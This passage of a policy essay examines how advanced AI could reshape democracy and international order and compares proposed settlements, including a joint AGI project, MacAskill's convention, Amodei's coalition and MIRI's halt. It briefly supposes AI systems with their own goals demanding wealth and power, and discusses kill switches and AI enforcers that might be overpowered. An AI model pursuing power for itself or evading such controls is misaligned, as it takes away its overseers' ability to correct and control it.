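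The trade half of the argument seems right at a 99% share, but it is much weaker at 50% or 70%, which are more plausible shares for the first years after AGI. Trade would still give the leader a reason to keep to shared rules in those years, although that reason would weaken each year if its lead kept growing.

### Whether governments would still need their citizens

Most adults in the eighteenth century had no say in government. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* suggests that industrialisation then gave ordinary people an unusual amount of power. Factories brought large numbers of workers together in cities, where they could form unions and stop production. Governments came to depend on taxes from millions of people and, in wartime, on their willingness to fight. According to the post, no single theory explains how much each of these contributed to democracy.

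The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have a well-known model of why elites gave up power. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich can offer them money, but the poor know the payments will stop once the danger has passed. This is another commitment problem. Giving the poor the vote solves it, because they can then keep taxes high after the threat has gone. In the model, however, the rich give up power only because a revolt might succeed.

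AI could make rulers less dependent on their people. *Extreme power concentration* points out that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers who could refuse an order. Machines that do the work of soldiers, police and officials would remove this check. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts that AI that replaces labour will entrench whoever already has power and give society less reason to care about people. Oil states are a well-known comparison. A government funded by oil does not need to tax its people, so it can ignore them, and a government funded by AI profits might do the same.

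Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, think AI could endanger democracy in two opposite ways. They draw on another idea of Acemoglu and Robinson's, that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a state too weak to keep order and one too strong for its people to control. State and society each keep trying to gain power over the other, so a country stays in the corridor only if both grow stronger together. Bullock and colleagues call the danger of too weak a state the "absent Leviathan" and the danger of too strong a state the "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.

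A despotic state could use AI to watch everyone in real time and to replace officials who might have objected to its commands. If powerful AI spreads widely, the risk is an absent state. Companies or criminal groups could run thousands of AI agents, outmanoeuvre slow government departments and ignore the law. Both would also harm an international order, because other countries could not trust a despot's promises, and a government that had lost control of its own AI companies could not make them obey a treaty.

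Some historical evidence supports the corridor idea. Bullock and colleagues cite research by Sam van Noort, who argues that factory employment makes mass protest "both more likely to occur and more costly to suppress". In the early twentieth century, democracies responded to this pressure with social insurance and formal bargaining between unions and employers. But the idea is not much use for prediction. It is consistent with AI making the state too strong, too weak or neither, and it leaves the width of the corridor unspecified.

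One of the paper's examples suggests that the danger of despotism will take time to develop. In a trial of fraud-detection software, a tax department learned which firms were fake, and inspections confirmed that they did not exist. The department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up. Information alone does not make a government powerful, so the danger would be greater once AI could also do the follow-up.

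How much work AI takes over also matters. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that labour's share of income falls towards zero if AI can do all essential work and keeps improving. If AI remains a tool that people use, or automates only some essential tasks, scarce human skill limits output and workers keep a share. In those cases, AI increases inequality at first, but the effect later fades, and workers who still do essential work can strike.

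### The case for liberalism forever

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), reject most of this pessimism. They define liberalism as a market economy under democratic government, and they argue that it corrects its own failures in ways that forecasters tend to miss. They compare this pessimism mainly to Karl Marx's. Marx correctly saw that early industrial capitalism pushed wages down and concentrated wealth, and he predicted a crisis that would end capitalism. Instead, voters in the liberal countries got welfare states, and wages rose far above their level in Marx's time.

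Much of their argument rests on selectorate theory, which explains policy by the number of supporters a leader needs to stay in power. A dictator who depends on a thousand generals and officials can buy each of them a villa, but for a prime minister who depends on twenty million voters, public goods such as schools, roads and research are the cheapest way to win support. The theory applies whether or not those voters work. If AI put most people out of a job, a majority would vote for redistribution.

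Goldstein and Salib think the comparison with oil states is a mistake. In the original theory, the state's income comes from abroad, and only a few people need to work to collect it. AI companies would produce their income at home, and citizens would own them. The owners could shut down production or refuse to pay tax, much as workers can strike today. If one company owned all the AI, they think a democracy could tax it heavily or take it over, because nearly every voter would benefit. They also mention Norway, which has great oil wealth and a responsive government.

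They also doubt that human work would become worthless, again because of comparative advantage. If computing power is scarce and there is plenty of valuable work, it is profitable to leave some tasks to people even when AI does them better, and the more valuable AI's time is, the more people can earn. This reverses if AI and people compete for the same scarce inputs. For example, an AI company might outbid people for the land and electricity they need to live.

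Their best evidence, which they could emphasize more, is that democracies already support many people whose labour they do not need. Rich countries spend roughly 8% of national income on public pensions, and pensioners neither work nor fight. Norway shows that the order of events matters, because it had been a democracy for decades before it found oil, while the Gulf monarchies were not democracies when they found theirs. An established democracy probably would not collapse just because its government gained a new source of income.

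The comparison with Marx is weaker than it looks. Marx was wrong about the rich democracies partly because workers had bargaining power, which came from organising, striking, and being indispensable in two world wars. AI may take that power away. Reform was also slow. British governments began seriously regulating factory work in 1833, but women did not get the vote on equal terms with men until 1928. Other industrial countries went through fascism or communism along the way. An intelligence explosion might allow only a few years for a similar adjustment.

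Selectorate theory has a related gap. It explains what leaders do when they need votes to stay in power, but the worry about AI is that they might stop needing them. Goldstein and Salib recognise that the threat of revolt could disappear and give two replies. AI systems might have goals of their own and demand a share of wealth and power, or new technology might make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens, giving leaders more reason to fear them. Neither reply is very reassuring. AI systems that gain power for themselves might not protect people, and arming citizens against a despotic state raises the risk of an absent state, one too weak to keep order.

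Owners of AI could bargain with a government, but most people might own very little of it. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes modelling by economists at the International Monetary Fund that used data on British households. The highest earners already had the most wealth and relied least on wages, so they stood to gain most if AI raised returns on capital. Goldstein and Salib point out that redistribution would let more people buy shares in AI. But the government would have to start redistributing before most voters had any shares to bargain with.

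The paper also says that the result depends on who owns the AI, and it lists four possibilities: a single system owned by the government, a few competing companies, many cheap models with broad ownership, and AI systems that own themselves. Its reply about oil states works well for competing companies but badly for a government monopoly, because a government that owned the only powerful AI would be much like one that owned the oil. This creates a problem for international agreements. One national project is easier to inspect than fifty companies, but it would give the government the independence from its citizens that threatens democracy.

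The pessimists' argument also has a weakness, because they tend to treat institutions as little more than a product of economic power. To end democracy, a government that no longer needed workers would still have to stop elections, silence courts and win over or replace the people who run both. Many of those people would resist for non-economic reasons. Weak democracies are in more danger, particularly the newer ones that tend to become less democratic after a shock. Strong democracies would be most at risk once AI could replace soldiers and officials, so they would be much safer with legal limits on such replacement in place before then.

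### What a democracy owes to foreigners

Goldstein and Salib say little about relations between states, and the mechanisms they describe mostly apply within a country. In selectorate theory, leaders have reasons to please voters, who don't include foreigners. Britain gave most men the vote in 1884 and over the next twenty years took control of large parts of Africa. A democratic AI power could share its wealth generously at home and still dictate terms to other countries.

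Democracy would still make the leading state's promises more believable and its voters more reluctant to bully other democracies. Both would limit how the state treats its partners, but neither would replace the incentive to cooperate that comes from needing them. These limits would be most useful if the state had already signed an agreement that its courts could enforce.

Under embedded liberalism, too, each government compensated only its own citizens who lost from trade. This worked because a country that lost its textile mills usually gained other industries it could tax. AI could cause unemployment everywhere while its profits go to one or two countries. The Philippine government, for example, could not tax a company in San Francisco to support call-centre workers who had lost their jobs to the company's software.

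Even governments that host AI firms could find it hard to tax them. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* predicts that production that needs few workers will move easily to wherever taxes and regulation are lightest. A country could respond by requiring that some essential goods be produced on its own territory, but if every country did this, there would be much less trade. Otherwise, governments would have to agree on a minimum tax and a way to share the revenue. After 1945 each country could build its own welfare state without such a treaty, but this time one might be necessary, and the country that would owe the most under it would have the least need to sign.

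## What settlements have been proposed, and how would they work?

Any settlement for advanced AI has to offer something to the state that needs a settlement least. Four designs are detailed enough to compare. Forethought has proposed two: a joint project to build AGI in which the United States holds most of the votes, and a month-long conference that begins when experts judge an intelligence explosion to be near. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants democracies to gain the lead together and then offer other countries a share. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, wants the United States and China to halt development before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking.

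### How Intelsat worked

The joint project copies Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. In the early 1960s the United States could have built the network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) finds that the United States committed to including other countries before they had put any real pressure on it. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race. The likely alternative was a private monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T, which would have concentrated on the profitable routes between America and Europe and earned the United States no goodwill in poorer countries. The network also needed ground stations abroad, which required some foreign consent.

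Congress created a company called COMSAT in August 1962 to take part on America's behalf. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements. The Americans had kept the talks out of the UN, where they expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country. European governments considered building a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and bargained as a bloc instead.

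Each member's votes were proportional to its investment share, which the negotiators based on forecasts of telephone traffic. *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives the United States 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. (Forethought's figure of 60.1% for the United States looks like a slip, since the listed shares total 100% only if the American share is 61.0%.) Members who joined later could hold at most 17% between them, so the American share could never fall below 83% of 61.0%, or about 50.6%.

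The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. On fourteen listed subjects, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, it needed the support of members with another 12.5 percentage points of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so it had to persuade at least one European government. But for some of these subjects, including budgets, the requirement fell to 8.5 if the members had not agreed after sixty days. European governments could therefore delay a budget the United States wanted, but they could not block it permanently if Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the United States.

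In return for these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. The interim agreement set 1970 as the target for having permanent rules in force, but the new treaty opened for signature in 1971 and took effect in February 1973. The delay suited the Americans because the old rules applied until then. Under the new treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. The United States could now block a decision only if at least three other board members also refused to support it. COMSAT also had to hand over management of the system by 1979.

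Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. It kept a near-monopoly for over a decade, and its members privatised it in 2001. This is a good example of strategic restraint in peacetime, since the United States gave up later influence in return for speed and early control, and then kept its promise. But everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and the United States would have gained little by breaking the agreement, because a network for telephone calls and television is not much use for dominating other countries and the American armed forces had their own satellites.

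### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany join them because they are essential to making chips. Taiwan is essential too, but the proposal leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries could buy shares and become voting members, and companies could buy non-voting shares.

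The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would speed up AI development at first. Forethought accepts that because it wants the project to be far enough ahead of everyone else to slow down or stop at dangerous moments.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains the central idea that allies need real influence over only a few decisions. These include which company does the work, what values the AI must have, when the project deploys a model, and whether it releases the model's files. The allies could insist, for example, that no AI be loyal to a single country or person. The United States would decide nearly everything else.

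| | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 61%, and never below about 50.6% | At most 40% | 52% |
| Ordinary decisions | Simple majority | Two-thirds of votes from at least four board members, or all but three board members | Simple majority |
| Major decisions | The United States plus 12.5 points, sometimes 8.5 | The same as for ordinary decisions | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
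| Could the United States block a decision alone? | Yes | No | Yes |

The allies' main protection is the rule that six of the nine founders must agree to a major decision, such as deploying a model, so any four allies could block one. The two-thirds rule for votes protects them less than it seems to. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the eight other founders 15%, and non-members who follow the rules 10%, with the remaining 23% for sale. Suppose companies bought 12 of those 23 points, and neither their shares nor the non-members' carried votes. The United States would then hold 52 of the 78 voting points, which is exactly two-thirds. The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits the rule about founders, so under that text the United States might be able to make major decisions alone.

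The project would also have physical protections, with half of its computers outside the United States and kill switches available to the leaders of all the founding countries. It would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking one would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Forethought does not know whether this is technically feasible. Even if it is, a government with soldiers at half of the data centres might keep using a model that the founders had already unlocked.

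Members would also promise to get the project's permission before training any model outside it with more than 10²⁷ operations. That limit now looks much too high. Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than a tenth as many operations, and a company could have built nearly all of those models without permission. The project could lower the limit, but it would have to do so soon after it was founded.

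Non-member countries that obey the limit would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries that break the limit. The United States would get financial contributions, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Forethought also lists threats that US allies could make, such as withholding chip-making machines or selling them to China. It thinks such threats will become more plausible once governments believe an intelligence explosion is close.

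The same belief could make the United States less willing to sign. Forethought acknowledges that if the country's lead were growing, the Intelsat trade could be less attractive to it. Intelsat's interim terms worked because the allies expected to bargain from a stronger position later. Forethought would have members negotiate permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first, but the United States might be far stronger by then. The rules for major decisions therefore matter more than the promise to renegotiate, because they would have to protect the allies even if that promise proved worthless.

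### Rules for a project that might govern the world

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* helps explain these choices by considering what would happen if the project gained too large a lead. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose instructions it will follow when its written principles are unclear, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AGI then designs much better AI before anyone else catches up, the board would become an unelected world government, because it would control systems that could disarm other countries or stop them from building their own.

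Forethought thinks this possibility strengthens the case for interim rules, because people would design a better world government after more thought and with help from advanced AI. It also favours fixed voting shares. A country could gain power under one person, one vote by creating millions of digital citizens, while one country, one vote would give each of about a hundred small states at least a hundred times the voting power per person of the United States. Forethought admits that fixed shares can become very unfair as populations change, which makes it more important that the interim rules actually expire.

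The case for limiting control to democracies is partly practical, since the United States would probably reject a global vote. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. A further argument is that extending control from democracies to the whole world would add relatively little representation. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten.

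This is a good argument against letting one person control AGI, but a poor one for excluding most of the world. The nine founding countries have roughly 760 million people, less than a tenth of humanity, and everyone else would live under a government they could not vote out. A coalition would still be much safer than a single state. Forethought claims only that the risk of an accidental world government counts in favour of these features, not that they are best overall.

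### A convention at the start of the explosion

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes settling many more questions at once. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month when AI crosses an agreed threshold. A panel of experts, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data, would decide when AI had crossed it. Countries that also paused, and did not steal models or commit other aggression, could send delegates to a convention.

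The delegates would spend the month drafting treaties. They would decide how far AI development could go and how many people should have access to superintelligence. They would also discuss new weapons, solar power in space, the oceans' fusion fuel, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. The United States would probably still make the final decisions, as MacAskill thinks it largely did on the UN Charter.

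The threshold has to come while other countries can still credibly threaten measures such as an embargo on chip-making equipment, and before AI is too dangerous. It also has to come late enough for politicians to see what is happening and for AI to help draft the settlement. An agreed date would turn a gradual change into an event that governments and campaigners could prepare for. MacAskill suggests that AI researchers could help enforce the pause by threatening to stop work if the United States broke its promise.

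He raises most of the serious objections himself:

- The United States could keep going and take everything. MacAskill replies that a pause would lower the risk of theft, supply cuts or an attack, that leaders will fear for their own positions, and that they care about more than national advantage.
- The treaties might be unenforceable once the United States is dominant. He answers that it might keep to them anyway, or that they could require joint development of AI from then on.
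- The plan suits only a medium-speed transition, one that takes several months to a few years. If the change took days or weeks, the delegates would arrive too late, and if it took decades, ordinary politics could cope. He thinks medium speed is the most likely.
- If the leader is only a few months ahead, even a one-month pause might be too long. He expects the lead to be longer than a month, which fits the estimate by Scher and colleagues that China is around six months behind, but he admits that the plan might fail here.
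- Governments could regulate each subject now. He considers this the best alternative, but it would forgo better information and AI advice, and he expects that planning a convention would encourage early drafting anyway.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum added that the experts might declare an explosion that was not happening, or that everyone might neglect slower dangers while waiting for one. The reader also thought that sceptical governments might promise more because they did not expect to have to deliver, though such promises would be hard to enforce.

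The disagreement between Anthropic and METR over a much simpler threshold suggests that the panel would have trouble identifying the right moment, particularly if it could not see the companies' unreleased models. By MacAskill's description, the right moment might even be now. The month is also very short. The San Francisco conference took two months to amend a draft for one organisation, and the great powers had already agreed on most of it. AI could speed up the drafting, but the US Senate would still have to ratify the results after the pause ended. The convention could work if governments arrived with nearly finished treaties and extended the pause until they had approved them.

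### A coalition of democracies

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described an "entente" in which democracies would secure their chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep key resources from adversaries. They would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer its benefits to countries that supported their strategy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, an article in the *Journal of Political Risk*, notes that the plan would first use these benefits to discourage autocracies from competing, and then use AI to defeat their censorship.

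By January 2026, Amodei was paying more attention to what democracies might do with such power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still wanted them to outpace autocracies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he approved of using AI to weaken autocracies from within, but he set absolute limits against mass surveillance and propaganda at home and worried that automated weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button". In May, Anthropic published a paper arguing that democracies have a large lead in computing power and mostly need to avoid wasting that lead.

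The fullest version is the global coalition Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Its members would share chips freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend one another, coordinate safety tests for powerful models, spread the economic gains and help each other through employment crises. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. For the United States, Amodei suggests banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and ensuring that courts or other legitimate authorities can stop them elsewhere. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

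This version is much closer to a liberal order than the 2024 one, because it combines trade, mutual defence and rules about how members treat their own people. But it has no voting system, court or secretariat. Amodei says that every member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", so the coalition could do little if the United States ignored a safeguard or used chips to threaten Canada. The later offer to other countries also depends on the members' goodwill, since they would be most able to withdraw it once they had the lead they wanted. Adopting Forethought's rule that six of nine founders must approve major decisions would give the allies some of the protection they lack under Amodei's proposal.

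The physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the plan would harm American security, because only the machines would win a race with China. This objection is strong if nobody can control the AI. Amodei's answer in 2026 is to require independent tests and let governments block unsafe models. That would help only if the coalition had a long enough lead to stop when a model failed. *Current Affairs*, a left-wing American magazine, calls the division between good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic, and points to the conduct of the present US government. A rule that members could enforce against Washington would partly address that complaint.

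Ryan (*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Toda Peace Institute, 2026) argues that inspectors have to go where the dangers are, including countries the members do not trust. Countries are also less likely to obey rules they had no part in writing. Ryan points out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency included rivals as well as friends. The comparison supports Ryan's case for including rivals, but less so the case for fairness, because the treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons and banned them for every other member. A coalition can be a good way to organise democracies, but it gives China no reason to accept limits, and openly planning to weaken China's government from within gives it a reason to steal models or sabotage data centres.

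### An American and Chinese halt

MIRI's proposal, by contrast, depends on China. MIRI believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe wherever it was built, so it wants to stop everyone from building it. Its *Summary* (2026) describes an agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted in 2025. Other countries could join, but an Executive Council would govern by unanimous consent, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. Each could veto decisions by the other or by the technical staff who run the system.

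The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Any run above 10²² would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Anyone who owned more than 16 advanced chips would have to move them to monitored buildings; 16 such chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build specialised systems for uses such as medical diagnosis.

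The agreement would also restrict research on more capable general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training over many sites, because better methods would soon make the limit on training useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in four years could match one that takes 81 times as many today, or about 8 × 10²⁵.

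A state that broke the rules would first face closer monitoring or sanctions. As a last resort, members could attack the facilities building superintelligence, even in countries that had never signed. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but the others could use that year to make sure it lacked the means to build superintelligence. This withdrawal rule is much stricter than the ABM Treaty's, which let the United States leave on six months' notice and keep its technology.

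MIRI wants the agreement to take effect as soon as governments are willing, not when AI reaches a measured threshold. Smaller steps, such as a hotline and advance notice of large training runs, would come first. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the relevant safety problems. The draft assumes that the halt will begin before AI can do much AI research. Scher and colleagues say that once such AI exists, governments will have to control how people run it as well as how they train new models. METR's evidence about Anthropic suggests that this point is near or has already passed, so a treaty signed in 2027 would probably need more intrusive rules than those in MIRI's draft.

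This is a security pact between two great powers, and neither has to be liberal to join. It doesn't commit members to open trade or elections. Japan and Germany would have to admit inspectors without having a vote on the council, while China would have the same veto as the United States. Governments would also gain new powers to track chips and question researchers, which an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate far more power, perhaps in the hands of ten people or fewer, and that narrow legal limits and multilateral controls could reduce the abuse. This is a fair reply if superintelligence is close and its owners could control it, but the pact would still be only the lesser danger to freedom rather than a liberal institution.

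MIRI's agreement would nevertheless bind the United States more tightly than any other design. It could also protect a liberal order indirectly, because while the halt lasted, no state could use an intelligence explosion to escape its need for allies, trading partners and workers. Governments would have years to negotiate everything the agreement leaves out.

### Wider membership

Ryan would begin with a UN General Assembly process on how to verify limits on frontier AI. The countries most exposed to cyberattacks and engineered diseases would have a central part in setting standards, and a body with wide membership would have the authority to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. Forethought considers having the UN lead the AGI project itself. It thinks a UN-led project would be more legitimate than one run by democracies and more likely to include China. However, it thinks such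 a project would also be less feasible, more favourable to authoritarian governments and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council.

Another design, multi-sovereign deterrence, builds on the sabotage threats that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. An international organisation would keep most of the world's frontier computing in a few secure places and coordinate AI development there. The organisation or any member state could shut down dangerous work. This would make it hard for the organisation or any one government to seize control, but would also let a government stop useful work just because a rival stood to gain from it.

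### Which designs would make a liberal order

| Design | Who joins | Who decides | What starts it | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine democracies at first, then others | The United States, with allied consent on major questions | A deal between the United States and a group of allies | Training above 10²⁷ operations outside the project |
| MacAskill's convention | Countries that pause their own AI development | Mostly the United States, with advice from others | A threshold judged by experts | All frontier development for a month, then whatever the treaties say |
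| Amodei's coalition | Democracies, then countries that meet their standards | Each government for itself | Agreement among democracies | Unsafe models, AI-powered repression and chip sales to adversaries |
| MIRI's agreement | The United States and China, then everyone | The United States and China, each with a veto | Political will, preferably now | Training above 10²⁴ operations and related research |
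| Ryan's UN process | All UN members | A body with broad membership | A General Assembly process | The most dangerous systems |

Amodei's coalition comes closest to a liberal order because it covers trade, security and domestic freedom. But without a way to restrain its strongest member, it would depend on American goodwill, as the old order did. Intelsat for AGI would partly restrain its strongest member, but it covers only a single project. It could be one institution within a liberal order, as the European Coal and Steel Community was. If the project became a world government, its voting rules would matter more than any other treaty. MacAskill's convention is a procedure, so it could produce a liberal settlement or an American empire that treats other countries courteously, depending on what the delegates signed.

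MIRI's agreement and Ryan's UN process are forms of arms control. Either could exist alongside a coalition of democracies, much as nuclear treaties with Moscow existed alongside NATO. Running both at once would be hard, because the coalition would try to deny China advanced chips while the arms-control agreement would call for China to reveal where it kept the chips it already had.

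## What would middle powers, China and poorer countries gain?

Researchers and executives in the United States and Britain wrote most of these designs, but an order also needs the consent of other countries. Those countries will compare its terms with what they could get by refusing, which depends mostly on what they can withhold. Some middle powers make things that no AI company can do without. China has its own AI industry and nuclear weapons. The poorest countries have much less to withhold, though a treaty that limited AI would still need their help.

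### What middle powers fear and what they have

Most middle powers use AI that runs on other countries' computers. In *The AI Divide* (*Foreign Affairs*, February 2026), Winter-Levy and Leicht point out that a country cannot stockpile AI as it can weapons or oil. They expect countries such as France, India and Britain to suffer job losses and AI-assisted crime whether or not they can use the best models. They also warn that the United States or China could cut off access to gain leverage.

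The United States did cut off access four months later. According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), Anthropic had just offered its strongest model, Mythos, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Within two weeks, the US government ordered the company to end all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) adds that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

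While Fable was still offline, Anton Leicht, who co-wrote *The AI Divide*, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the order was a red herring because Americans had lost the model too. This seems too generous. The order singled out foreigners, and Americans lost access only because of a technical problem that could be fixed before the next such order.

How much a country would be hurt by losing access to the best AI models depends on how fast AI improves and how far those models are ahead of cheap alternatives. The country can switch to free models if they stay close behind, but in the worst case, where progress is fast and the gap is wide, it may never catch up. Winter-Levy finds that controlling an essential part of the supply chain helps a country in almost every case, and helps most in the worst case.

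The table lists what middle powers could bargain with. Its talent figure comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, which estimates that 37% of top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones.

| Asset | Main holders | Scale | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing advanced chips | The Netherlands | ASML is the only maker | American export rules cover some foreign equipment, and existing chips keep working |
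| Fast memory | South Korea | Two of the three makers | The third maker is American |
| Electricity and land | Canada, Norway and others | One gigawatt runs roughly a million chips, about a twentieth of the world's total | Large sites take years to build |
| Factories and production data | Japan, South Korea, Germany | Decades of experience in precise manufacturing | China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 |
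| Customers | Europe and the Pacific | 1.5 billion people in a trading bloc that Carney wants to create | Firms that give up the best AI may lose to foreign rivals |
| Talent | Many countries | About 31% of top researchers | American companies can pay more |

Supplying machines gives a country more lasting leverage than supplying data. Chipmakers continually need ASML's equipment and expertise, but an AI company that has bought a hospital system's records may never need the seller again. Winter-Levy and Leicht therefore want governments to screen foreign takeovers of such assets to keep owners from selling them too cheaply.

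### Helping the United States in return for guarantees

In a 2026 post for Forethought, Tom Davidson proposes a bargain for liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They would help the United States reach superintelligence before China and outcompete it in the industrial expansion that followed. In return, their companies would get the best models on the same terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get comparable access to military AI.

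Davidson hopes this would be enough to keep them prosperous. AI needs factories, skilled people and trusted brands to produce anything of value, and most of those are outside the United States. He suggests that middle powers host data centres, use AI widely, and buy large stakes in AI companies once these go public, so that the United States would lose more by cutting them off. Later they might demand kill switches that could destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise.

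The plan also relies on the threat to sell chips and chip-making machines to China instead. Davidson admits that this is far outside what governments would consider today. The threat is least believable from the countries with the most to sell. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China or its ally North Korea, and the sales would strengthen China. A threat to slow deliveries to everyone would be more credible, though less frightening. Brookings would avoid threats, arguing that they would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to prevent and that mutual dependence is already a reason for restraint.

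If the United States pulls far ahead anyway, Davidson suggests that middle powers ask for a slowdown and for a superintelligence designed to refuse to help any government crush them. The United States could still become as rich as it liked, but it could not use AI to attack middle powers or interfere with their sovereignty. In the optimistic case, it has little desire to conquer Britain or Japan, so it would give up little and gain their cooperation.

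Davidson raises a serious objection to his own idea. The promise would hold only if the owner could never switch off or replace the system, as with the AI enforcers that Moorhouse considers. Inspectors would have to judge whether people and other AI systems could overpower it, which Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war. More realistically, he suggests that allies ask now to see the written principles behind the AI that the US government uses, and insist that military AI obey international law. These requests are modest, but middle powers can make them while they still have something to offer.

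He also asks whether stronger middle powers would benefit others. They would preserve democracy if the American system failed, and would want several American AI companies to compete for their business. But more independent powers could also mean more wars and more races to build dangerous technology.

### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht prefers a smaller bargain, in which a middle power would help an AI company build a large data centre and the company would promise to sell its models in that country whenever it sold them in the United States. Leicht thinks a country that could get a gigawatt of capacity running in one to two years could probably make such a deal.

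Leicht would negotiate with companies because Washington tends to bring unrelated disputes into talks. In December 2025 a technology agreement between Britain and the United States stalled after the Americans brought up British food safety standards. A company with billions of dollars invested abroad would also have a reason to lobby for exemptions. For the most sensitive models, he expects that allies would also have to meet American security standards, including limits on their firms' ties to China.

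This is a practical plan for ordinary commercial access, but it would be weakest in an emergency, when a government is least likely to listen to lobbyists. Some countries would also struggle to attract the data centres. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industrial electricity costs three times as much in Britain as in the United States. OpenAI has pulled back from a large British project, citing energy prices and copyright rules.

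If such deals fail, Leicht proposes that middle powers build a frontier model together. His ideal group is the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea, with Taiwan if possible. He guesses that the project would need about $500 billion over four years and three million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips. These economies produce roughly $33 trillion a year, so it would take about 0.4% of their income each year. They could afford that, but Leicht thinks waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the price.

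Leicht does not expect the project to happen. It would depend on American chips and, at first, on American AI to write its software, and the US government could withhold both. Britain, Japan and South Korea would also risk their good relations with Washington by joining, so the project would probably have to start without them. It would then have ASML's machines but not Korean memory chips. A cheaper project that stayed a few months behind the leaders would not solve the problem either, because the fear is that a lead of a few months will grow.

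### Acting without the United States

Carney wants coalitions that do not need American approval. In his Davos speech, he argued that countries that negotiate separately with a hegemon compete to be the most accommodating. His proposals include linking the European Union with the Pacific trade pact, forming buyers' clubs for critical minerals, and having democracies cooperate on AI.

Carney credited the general approach, "value-based realism", to Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland. It means holding to principles such as sovereignty and human rights while working with governments that do not share all of them. In 2024 Stubb also called for five new permanent seats on the UN Security Council, two each for Africa and Asia and one for Latin America. No single state would have a veto, and a member that waged an illegal war would be suspended. All five current permanent members would have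 to agree to these changes, so they have almost no chance of being adopted soon. Carney's coalitions can start without anyone's permission, but they offer less to countries that want a say over war and peace.

In October 2026 a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the European Union to write a Middle Power Charter. *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) compares the proposed charter to the Atlantic Charter, the statement of principles Roosevelt and Churchill issued in 1941. But Roosevelt led a country that was about to become the strongest in the world, and no middle power is in that position.

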